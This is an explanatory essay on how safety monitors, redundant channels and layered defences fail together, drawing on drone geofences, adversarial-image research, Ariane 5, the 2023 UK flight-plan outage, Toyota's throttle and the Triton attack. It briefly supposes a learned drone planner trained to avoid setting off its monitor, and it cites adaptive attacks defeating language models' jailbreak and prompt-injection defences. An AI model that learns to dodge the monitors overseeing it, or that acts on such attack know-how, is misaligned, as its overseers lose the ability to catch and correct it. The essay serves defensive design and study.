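# Safety architectures with shared failure modes: how single, coupled and separated defences compare against an adversary

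## What are monitors, coupling and single points of failure?

A safety architecture is the arrangement of monitors, fallbacks and redundant channels that keeps a system from doing harm when part of it fails. Aircraft and nuclear reactors have had such arrangements for decades, and designers of drones, self-driving cars and AI models now build their own. All these architectures depend on the defences still working after the main system fails. This is often less certain than a diagram suggests, because defences drawn as separate boxes may share a battery or a sensor. An attacker can deliberately look for that shared part, which an accident would hit only by chance.

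The vocabulary varies between industries and even within one. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety Classification for I&C Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* notes that regulators often define concepts such as redundancy and separation vaguely or inconsistently. A delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted area can illustrate most of the terms.

### The parts of a safety architecture

A *safety function* is something a system must do to prevent a named harm. For example, the drone must stay inside its permitted area so that it does not come down on a crowd outside. A *monitor* is a component that checks another component's behaviour and can block, override or report it, such as a program that compares the drone's position with a stored boundary. When the monitor intervenes, a simpler behaviour or controller, called a *fallback*, takes over. The drone's fallback could be to land immediately.

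A *channel* is one complete path from inputs to action that can perform a safety function by itself. For example, a position sensor, a small processor and a motor cut-off form a channel if together they can end the flight without using the autopilot. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the word a little more narrowly in its 2022 glossary of nuclear safety and security terms, for connected components that initiate a single output.

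*Redundancy* means having more than one component or channel for the same function. An airliner with two engines, for example, can land on one. *Diversity* means using different designs, software, hardware or sensors for that function, so that they are less likely to fail in the same way. A drone might measure its height by both air pressure and laser. The European Nuclear Society's entry *Diversity* makes the same distinction, describing diverse devices as redundant ones that work on different physical or technical principles. The IAEA also counts different manufacturers and design teams as sources of diversity. A spare of the same design helps when a part wears out, but it also contains any mistake in that design.

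A *layer* is one of several defences arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The drone could have a route check before take-off, a boundary check in flight and a parachute. Nuclear engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, and the IAEA describes the independent effectiveness of the levels as "a necessary element" of it. Designers have to establish that independence, because adding another level does not create it.

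### One cause, several failures

A *single point of failure* is an element whose failure alone defeats the safety function. The standard example is the engine of a single-engined aircraft, which Koopman (2014) uses in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* to show how easily the problem returns. Adding a second engine removes the single point of failure, but if both engines draw fuel from one pump, the pump becomes a new one.

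If that pump stops and both engines stop with it, the result is a *common-cause failure*, the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. The IAEA counts design and manufacturing deficiencies, maintenance errors, natural events and unintended cascades from a failure elsewhere in the plant among such causes. It uses "common mode failure" only for cases in which the components also fail in the same way. Common-cause failures are rare in nuclear plants, but they can seriously reduce the availability of safety systems (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026, *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*).

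Koopman argues that a software task should not monitor its own actions for faults, because a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the check wrong too. He also considers it insufficient to move the check to another task on the same chip. Citing research on fault-tolerant computers, he treats any two functions on one chip as a single point of failure, since a fault anywhere on the chip can have arbitrary effects elsewhere on it.

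He also warns about failures that nobody notices. If one of two engines stops, the crew must know at once so that they can divert before the other stops too. Monitors are especially prone to unnoticed failures, because one that has crashed can look the same from outside as one that has found nothing wrong. Without regular tests, nobody may notice the crash until the drone is already heading for the boundary.

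*Independence* has a statistical sense and a design sense. Two components are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the other's probability of failure. They are independent in design if they share no identified cause of failure, though they may still share one that nobody has identified. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) requires applicants to look for shared causes outside the aircraft too. *COR*, the CAA's containment requirements for drones, lists hail, ice, lightning, bird strikes and electromagnetic interference as outside events that may invalidate a claim of independence.

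Car engineers also recognise a weaker condition than independence. *Independence and Non-interference* (Leeman, Degoul and Chaussis, 2009) requires independence between a function and the safety mechanism that guards it, but only absence of interference between parts of different criticality that must coexist. For example, a memory partition on the drone's computer could prevent one kind of interference by stopping a crashed route planner from overwriting the monitor's data. It would not protect against a power supply failure that shuts down both programs.

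### Tight coupling, and coupling in general

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the word "coupling" its best-known meaning in the study of accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted risky systems by whether their parts interact in linear or complex ways and whether they are tightly or loosely coupled.

Tight coupling is a lack of slack. Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists its features: processing cannot wait, the steps follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there are few spare supplies, machines or people. Any buffers have been designed in beforehand, and operators have little chance to improvise others. A fault therefore spreads before anyone can step in. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US government health agency's summary of the book, stresses that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has started,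 and says that hospitals are the only health care organisations that fit this description.

Coupling and complexity vary independently. In Perrow's account, a dam is linear, because a failure in it is easy to understand, but tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate the broken part from the rest. A university is complex, because its parts interact in many unexpected ways, but loosely coupled, because a substitute can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can retract a bad decision. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable, though rare, in systems with both tight coupling and complex interactions. His leading case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where four failures coincided that operators could have handled individually.

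Without the adjective "tight", *coupling* means any dependence through which a fault in one component, or an attack on it, can affect another, however slowly. This includes the dependence between a monitor and the system it watches. An auditor who checks a company's accounts once a year has plenty of time, but if she sees only the ledgers the company gives her, her audit is coupled to those ledgers and a false entry can mislead her. Perrow calls such links "common-mode connections", but he counts them among the marks of complexity rather than tight coupling.

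A drone can have both kinds of coupling. At 15 metres a second it crosses a 30-metre margin in two seconds, which leaves a person on the ground little time to act, so the system is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Whether an automatic monitor does any better depends on coupling in the wider sense, meaning what the monitor shares with the software flying the drone towards the boundary.

### Random faults and adversaries

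Given enough flight hours, engineers can estimate how often random faults occur, such as motors wearing out or solder joints cracking. Regulators write rules in terms of these rates. One way to meet the CAA's requirements is to show that the probability of a drone leaving its operational volume is below 10⁻³ per flight hour, or below 10⁻⁴ at the highest level of robustness. A fleet flying 10,000 hours a year at those limits would average about ten exits a year under the looser standard and one under the stricter.

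An adversary has no such rate, because an adversary chooses the time, the input and the target. *SAFEGUARD*, a NASA paper on keeping drones inside boundaries (Young, Dill and colleagues, 2017), lists signal attenuation, multipath (reflected signals that confuse the receiver) and jamming among the weaknesses of satellite navigation. Buildings weaken and reflect signals, but the effect averages out over many flights. A person with a jammer can choose the flight and wait until the drone is ten metres from the boundary.

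Software defects fall between the two. A defect makes the program fail whenever a particular input arrives, rather than at random or through wear. If that input occurs in one of every million flights in ordinary operation, engineers can treat the defect as if it had a failure rate. But an adversary who finds the input can supply it on every flight.

Attacks also have frequencies, which insurers and police forces count, but these change with the defence. If an attack works, others will copy it, and if a new check stops it, attackers will try something else. Last year's attack figures are therefore a poor guide to next year's, unlike figures for motor failures.

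Official methods mostly treat safety and security separately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) includes a method for assessing drone operations that aims at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. That target covers only accidents, because the method leaves security outside its scope, although national authorities may consider cybersecurity separately. The IAEA has two definitions of defence in depth, one for safety, in which the levels would have to fail before harm follows, and one for security, in which an attacker has to have "overcome or circumvented" the layers. An attacker can circumvent the layers even when every one of them works exactly to specification.

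### The delivery drone

A drone carries parcels across a town. A learned planner, which is a neural network trained on earlier flights, proposes a route based on the destination, the wind and the battery level. Nobody can tell from the network why it proposes one route rather than another, so the operator has added a geofence monitor, a short conventional program that checks the drone's position against the edge of the permitted area and can force a landing.

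The geofence can follow the scheme of Safeguard, a prototype from NASA's Langley Research Center. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues) describes three nested boundaries. The hard boundary is the legal limit, which the drone should never cross. The terminate boundary lies inside it at a distance ε, the farthest the drone could still travel after its motors lose power. The warning boundary lies further in, at a distance that depends on ρε, where ρ is a number greater than 1 set by the operator. Crossing the warning boundary gives the autopilot a chance to turn back, and crossing the terminate boundary ends the flight. The system continuously recalculates ε, so a faster drone gets a wider margin. For a drone that lands under power, ε has to cover the distance it may travel on the way down.

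In the first version of the drone, the planner and the monitor read the same satellite-navigation receiver and run on the same computer. Readers may want to list everything the two share before going on.

The receiver and the computer are the obvious single points of failure, and real drones are often built this way. According to Dill and colleagues, geofences on commercial drones typically use the same sensors, processor and operating system as the autopilot, so "if the autopilot system fails, the geofence fails". They also count satellite positioning as a single point of failure. In *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, Stevens and Atkins (2016) likewise found geofences built into autopilots that rely on one set of hardware and software for every aspect of flight.

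On a plain reading, the first version would not meet the CAA's medium level of robustness, under which no single failure of the drone, or of an external system that supports it, may take the drone beyond the ground buffer around its operating area. An independent flight termination system is one accepted remedy. Safeguard is a system of this type, separate from the autopilot and with its own positioning equipment. Young and colleagues also tested it with a network of ground transmitters as a second source of position, because another satellite receiver would depend on the same satellites.

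Receivers and computers are only part of the list, however. A monitor and the system it watches can share any of five things:

- Evidence: the measurements or records that both rely on, such as one position signal or one boundary map.
- Software or design: a common code library, specification or design team, which can put the same mistake into both.
- Computing platform: the processor, memory, operating system, clock or power supply.
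- Authority to change or disable: one account, update or operator that can alter or switch off both.
- Training pressure: rewards that teach the planner to avoid setting off the monitor, whether or not its routes are safe.

The description of the drone answers only the questions about evidence and platform. To answer the others, an inspector would need to find out who wrote the routine that converts coordinates, whether one maintenance login can update both programs, and whether the planner lost points in training each time the geofence forced a landing. Adding a second receiver and a second computer would not change any of those answers.

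## Why can one strong defence fail against an adaptive adversary?

A designer who worries about shared causes of failure might prefer one very good defence to several that depend on each other. The usual evidence for such a defence is a low miss rate, meaning that it lets through only a small fraction of the dangerous cases in a test. That fraction is an average over the test cases, but an attacker chooses which input to use.

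### Average and worst-case miss rates

Suppose the operator of the delivery drone simulates 10,000 flights that head out of the permitted area, and the geofence fails to stop ten of them, a miss rate of 0.1%. If all ten left by the same street, where tall buildings reflect the satellite signal, the geofence may fail on nearly every flight along that street. The overall miss rate is low because few simulated flights use that street, but an attacker can choose it every time.

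The two quantities can be written side by side. If D is the distribution of test cases and S is the set of inputs an attacker can supply, then

- average miss rate = P(the defence misses x), with x drawn at random from D;
- worst-case miss rate = the largest value of P(the defence misses x) for any x in S.

For a defence that always treats the same input the same way, the worst-case rate is 1 if the defence misses any input in S, and 0 otherwise. A million independent tests without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the average rate is below about three in a million. But they would give almost no information about the worst case, because S may contain far more than a million inputs and D may rarely produce some of them.

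Even an attacker who guesses blindly can succeed through repetition. If a defence misses 0.1% of independent attempts, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The probability reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 99% after about 4,600. Cutting the miss rate to 0.01% lowers the probability for 1,000 attempts to about 10%, but it returns to 63% after 10,000 attempts. If the defence has no randomness, the attempts must differ, because repeating an input gives the same result.

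Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, and a thief without feedback may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 30 tries. Many defences give similar feedback. An image classifier, for example, gives a score to each possible label, and an attacker can see whether a small change to the image has raised the score of a wrong label.

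An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate the best change to make. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the most common method. The attacker defines a loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong, and calculates its gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the permitted size, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Other methods need only the classifier's scores, or only its final label. An *adaptive adversary* is an attacker who knows or learns how a defence works and chooses inputs to defeat it.

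### Published defences against adversarial images

Much of the public evidence about adaptive adversaries comes from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly enough to look the same to a person but still make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers mostly test defences on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). They limit how much the attacker may change each image and report the defended classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

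Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not mathematically proven, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the classifier still made mistakes on images close to the original, but the defence hid the slope an attacker would follow to find them. Some defences included a rounding step, which has no useful slope. Others added randomness, so that the slope changed each time the attacker computed it, or chained together so many computations that the slope vanished or exploded.

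The researchers got around a rounding step by running the real defence forwards and using a smooth approximation of it only to calculate the gradient. Against randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Four of the results show what the original tests had missed:

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack | What the original test lacked |
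|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | Averaging over many random patterns, which the designers thought computationally impossible |
| Compressing, patching or otherwise transforming the image | Over 60% | 0% | A way to estimate gradients through random or non-smooth steps |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image before classification | 46% | 9% | An attack on the redrawing step and the classifier together |
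| Thermometer encoding (rounded pixel values), with training on attacked images | 80% | 30% | A smooth approximation of the rounding step |

The designers' own results for the thermometer defence contained a warning sign. Images made to fool a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, yet an attack with full access cut it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the attack with full access must have been poor. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list does not catch every case.

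The two defences that survived both used *adversarial training*, in which designers generate attacked images during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%, but that was close to what their designers had claimed.

Defences continued to fail after this episode, even though designers now knew that they had to attack their own. By 2020 nearly all designers did so, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and got past all of them. In most cases their attacks left the defended classifier no more accurate than an undefended baseline.

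Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but the designers often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Other attacks maximised a loss that did not track success, so even a perfect search could have failed to find an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. However, no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. They claimed only that the evidence for the defences was inadequate, not that the ideas behind them were worthless.

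Combining several weak defences does not solve the problem either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. The first, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and raises an alarm if they disagree. The second polls a general classifier and a set of specialist classifiers, and the third runs three separately published detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it. The designers of the first two had tested them against a *static* adversary, who uses standard attacks and does not know about the defence. In those tests, feature squeezing distinguished altered from unaltered digits with 99.74% accuracy.

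He et al. designed their attacks to account for every defence in a combination. The attacks beat feature squeezing and the specialists on every image tried, although only 100 test images were drawn from each dataset. They measured the strength of a defence by how much they had to alter an image to beat it. Against the three detectors, the necessary change rose by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18 on their scale, but was still imperceptible. On digits, feature squeezing required 23% more change than its stronger component alone, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it required less change than its stronger component. These are the smallest changes the search found, so smaller ones may exist.

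### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, adaptive attacks had bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Adversarial training has made progress since 2018, but it is slow and expensive. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust classifiers, the newest from 2024. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of images correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust classifiers with accuracies between 38.8% and 53.6%, even though the attacker may change each colour value by only half as much.

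More computing power alone is unlikely to bring classifiers up to human accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many image classifiers of different sizes and extrapolated from the results. They predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced chips of the time. In a small experiment, people also scored about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. The best classifier scored about 75%, so about ten of the 25 points it lost may be due to a fault in the test.

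New defences still fail when attacks are adapted to them. One recent design gives the classifier an extra "dummy" class for every real one and trains it to put attacked images there. If an altered picture of a cat lands in "dummy cat", the defence reports "cat". Standard attacks push the image away from the real class, which drives it into the dummy class. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pushed the image away from both classes, and the defence's measured accuracy fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

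*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar drop for simple ways of cleaning images on web-shop pages before an AI agent reads them. Compressing the images gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The samples were small, but the two figures' uncertainty ranges do not overlap. In privacy research, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defences against reconstructing a model's training images had looked strong partly because researchers tested them with fixed attacks.

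Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks could get past language models' defences against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material it reads). In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues expect progress to be harder with language models than with images. Attacks on language models usually lack a clear definition of success and a limit on what the attacker may change. The image problem has both, and they still call it "largely unsolved".

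### What a certificate guarantees

Some researchers reply that a designer can prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, rather than guess which attacks will come. A *certified* defence comes with such a proof for each input. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved its exact guarantee.

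The method makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and lets an ordinary classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. Suppose the top label appears with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

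where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1). For example, if σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. A change of that size could alter a single pixel by about 163 of 255 steps, or many pixels by much less.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how far the share of copies with the top label can fall. Cohen and colleagues found the classifier for which this share would fall fastest and chose R so that the top label still has the largest share even for that classifier. The result therefore holds for any classifier and any attack method, including future ones.

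Guaranteeing robustness to larger changes covers fewer images and lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of images against changes smaller than 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. For changes up to 3.0, they could certify 12% of images, and ordinary accuracy was 44%. The certified figures are lower limits on worst-case accuracy, because an image without a certificate may still resist every attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two.

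A smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of classifier runs per image, and describes even that rate as too high for security-critical uses. An attacker who could obtain 1,000 independent certificates at that rate would have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false one. Other methods give certificates without this element of chance.

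A larger weakness is that the certificate covers only changes within its *threat model*, the stated limits on what an attacker can do. A person may not notice a change much larger than R if it is a smooth shift in colour or brightness. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) used large but subtle changes to make certified classifiers give a wrong label with a strong certificate. The certificate was mathematically correct, because small further changes would not alter the label, but the label was already wrong. A certificate does not show whether an image is clean or altered, as *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also stresses, and an attacker can even use the certified radius to find smaller successful changes.

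Defences without certificates also fail outside their threat model. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack reduced two standard methods of cleaning images with a generative model to 0.0% accuracy. The attack made smooth, natural-looking changes to the images, without the usual limit on their size.

### When one defence is enough

One defence can be enough against an adaptive adversary if someone has shown that it works on every input the adversary can supply. Testing can show this when the interface allows few inputs. For example, if a drone accepts height commands only in whole metres from 0 to 120, an engineer can test all 121 commands. Camera images and radio signals have too many possible values to test, so the engineer needs a proof. The engineer also needs a reason to believe that the attacker cannot go beyond the proof's assumptions, because a limit chosen to make the proof possible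 may not constrain the attacker.

Without a proof, one defence may still be acceptable if the attacker gets few attempts and learns little from them. If a defence misses 0.1% of attacks, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 1%, so locking an account after ten failures helps a lot. It stops helping if the attacker can open new accounts or practise on a copy of the defence. Slowing each attempt helps less, and Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The harm from a single miss must also be tolerable, as it is for a spam filter but not for a drone above a crowd.

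The drone's geofence program is short enough that an engineer could prove it orders a landing whenever it receives a position outside the boundary. The proof would not show that the received position is the drone's real one. If an attacker sends the receiver a false signal that places the drone inside the boundary, the program will correctly do nothing while the drone flies out.

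## How do a monitor and the system it watches come to fail together?

Even without a false signal, a fault in the main system can also disable the monitor that should have caught it, because the two systems have something in common.

DO-178B, the airborne software standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 1992, requires that the failure causing a hazard not also disable the monitor and its protective mechanism (section 2.3.3). The current edition, DO-178C (2011), keeps this rule in section 2.4.3. Developers must also build the monitor's software with the rigour required for the worst failure of the monitored function, and check that the monitor catches the faults it was designed to catch. They may then develop the monitored function less rigorously. Wrongly claiming that the monitor is independent can therefore leave a less rigorously developed function unguarded.

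### Shared software

A backup that runs the same program as the main unit also contains its mistakes.

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996 for this reason. It measured its attitude and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. There were two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), established the sequence:

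1. The software included a routine for aligning the unit before lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but its designers kept it so that both rockets would have common software.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value related to that velocity became too large for the 16-bit integer into which the routine converted it.
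3. The conversion had no protection against this, so the program raised an exception, which is an error signal. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception, and the standby unit did so 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine.
4. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already stopped.
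5. The active unit now sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The designers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that the three could not grow too large. The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip has failed, it makes sense to stop it and use the spare, but in this case the rule switched off two healthy units.

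Different software in the standby unit could have prevented this shared failure, but only if it had also been written to a different specification. Two teams working from the same specification might both have built a unit that ran the alignment routine in flight and shut down after any exception. Neither team would have had Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the requirements. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended confining an exception to the task that raised it, where feasible, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. Those measures would probably have kept the rocket under control even with identical units.

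The UK's air traffic control service had a similar failure on 28 August 2023, in the system that prepares flight plans for controllers. Its primary and backup had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms. However, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that they ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

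At 08:32 the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software looked for the points where the route entered and left UK airspace. It rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan; the European network that distributes plans had added them. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore chose an exit point that came long before the entry point on the route.

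The primary system raised an exception and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data would reach controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and did the same. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. Staff could manually enter about 60 plans an hour, while the system typically processed 800 in a busy hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people.

Restarting the system did not help. The message switch that fed it kept each plan until the system confirmed processing it, so the switch resent the same plan after every reconnection. The fault lasted more than four hours, until the supplier's engineers told staff to move the message to another queue.

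NATS, the company that runs the service, maintains that the primary "had not failed, but had acted as programmed". It considered stopping to be the safest response because the software could not tell whether one plan or many were at fault. Nobody reported a safety incident caused by the event, which supports the company's view on safety. Ariane 5, by contrast, could not safely stop receiving attitude data in flight. The panel still thought the NATS system should have set the faulty plan aside. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented data that had stopped the primary from reaching the backup.

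These cases concern a main unit and its backup, but a monitor has the same weakness if it shares code with the system it watches. If the drone's planner and geofence use the same routine to read position messages, a message that crashes the routine can stop both.

An attacker could also send such a message deliberately. The UK system had processed over 15 million plans without meeting this combination of waypoints, but that record would offer little protection against an attacker who knew the combination and could submit a plan containing it. Google has experienced both accidental and deliberate cases. High Scalability's *Strategy* recounts a lecture in which Jeff Dean, a Google engineer, explained how a single search, which engineers called a "query of death", could crash thousands of machines processing it in parallel. A speaker in a talk published by the software company LaunchDarkly recalled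 that attackers had used such queries against Google a couple of times.

One of Google's remedies was to send a request to a single machine first, so that the other machines never receive an input that has just crashed it. This keeps one input from crashing every copy of the software, without requiring a second version. It also adds a delay, which a search engine can tolerate more easily than a rocket that needs new attitude data every 72 milliseconds.

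### Shared platform

The best-known allegation that a shared processor undermined a car's fail-safes concerns Toyota's electronic throttle, and it remains contested.

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about the crash of a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, argued in his slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, that a software fault had probably held the throttle open. The main processor ran 24 tasks. One of them, called "Task X" in court, calculated how far to open the throttle, and another drove the throttle motor to that setting. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported that Barr called Task X the "kitchen-sink" task because it controlled so many functions.

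According to Barr, Task X also contained all five of the main processor's fail-safe modes, such as cutting fuel or limiting power when the pedal sensors disagreed. If corrupted memory stopped Task X, the motor task could keep holding the throttle at its last setting. The accelerator pedal would have no effect, and the fail-safes would have stopped along with the function they guarded. A watchdog, a timer that restarts a processor when its software stops reporting, should have caught this, but Barr said that, for most tasks, its design could not detect that the task had stopped.

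His slides include tests in which engineers deliberately stopped tasks in real cars. For 15 of the 24 tasks, at least one test produced no fail-safe response. In a test of Task X, the cruise control was set to 68 miles per hour, yet the car passed 90 and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

The same slides, however, describe one protection that survived the death of Task X, though it depended on what the driver did. A separate monitor chip compared brake signals and could cut the engine if the driver pressed or released the brake after the task had died. A driver who was already braking when the task died had to lift their foot off completely before the chip would act, which Barr considered dangerous to require in an emergency.

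Government investigators had reached a different conclusion about the electronics two years earlier. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* examined whether weaknesses in the throttle system could cause unintended acceleration. In 2011 the US Department of Transportation quoted the lead engineer's summary that there was "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The investigators had identified only mechanical causes: sticking pedals and pedals trapped in place.

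Barr replied that NASA had not ruled out a software cause and had worked from incorrect information. For example, Toyota had put the peak use of one critical memory area at 41%, whereas he calculated 94%. NASA also lacked the monitor chip's source code. But Barr could not say for certain which defect had caused the Oklahoma crash, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. He inferred a software fault from witness accounts, skid distances and the lack of a mechanical explanation.

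The jury found against Toyota, but jurors in a civil case decide which account is more likely, which does not establish a technical cause. Koopman (2014), whose argument against self-monitoring tasks appears earlier, testified alongside Barr, so his writing on the subject is not independent support. Barr's team read the code under a confidentiality agreement, so the analysis is hard for outsiders to repeat. The tests are reasonable evidence that stopping one task could disable both a control function and its fail-safes, but much weaker evidence that this happened in the crash.

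Barr proposed a separation that does not depend on settling the dispute. The monitor chip could restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said the chip already received the necessary signals and had room for the extra instructions, so the check would add no cost per car. It would keep working after Task X had stopped, as the aviation rule requires.

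### Shared authority

A monitor with its own software and hardware is still vulnerable if someone who controls the main system can also change the monitor. An attacker can then disable the monitor first and cause the dangerous condition later. The aviation rule does not clearly cover this sequence, because it concerns a single failure that does both.

The Triton attack of 2017 took this route at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant had an ordinary control system to run the process and a separate safety system to shut it down if, for example, pressure rose too high. The safety controllers, Triconex models made by Schneider Electric, each contained three processors that checked one another. This protects well against a broken processor, but when an engineer loads a new program, it goes to all three.

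FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, described the links in December 2017. Engineers programmed the safety controllers from a dedicated workstation. The attackers gained remote access to it, so some network path must have connected it to systems outside the safety network. They could then use the workstation's permission to write programs to the controllers.

Each controller also had a last barrier, a physical key switch that could block remote programming. Schneider Electric found that the switch had been in the programming position at the time, so the attackers were able to begin installing their own code. Some controllers then detected a mismatch between their processors and shut the plant down safely, which prompted the investigation. FireEye believed, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while preparing to cause physical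 damage.

The redundancy inside the controllers therefore helped only because the attackers made a mistake. If their code had loaded cleanly on all three processors, the controllers might have kept running with altered safety logic. An attacker who also controlled the ordinary system could then have pushed the process beyond its limits.

FireEye recommended keeping safety networks separate from control and office networks where possible, and keeping any workstation that programs safety controllers off all other networks. If other systems need readings from the safety system, a one-way link can send them out without letting commands in. The key should be in the programming position only during planned changes. This is especially useful against a remote attacker, who can't turn the key with a stolen password.

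### Shared maintenance

Maintenance can make systems that operate separately fail together, even when the people involved don't intend to weaken anything. One update can put the same defect into every layer, one stolen credential can give access to all of them, and one wrong configuration file can switch off several checks.

In June 2024, the company tested the original 2018 version of the UK flight-plan software, according to an addendum to the report by the Civil Aviation Authority's panel. That version also lacked the code to prevent a search for an exit point before the entry point, but it had another check that would have caught the nonsensical result, sent the plan to staff and let the system continue processing the others. The company had not known that this check existed.

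In 2021 the supplier substantially rewrote the software to support a new airspace arrangement, and the final version left the check out. The primary and the backup ran the same software, so both lacked the check. The company did not inspect the code during acceptance testing, and the regulator did not audit the change because the change seemed unlikely to create significant safety risks. The system ran for about two years before a flight plan exposed the omission.

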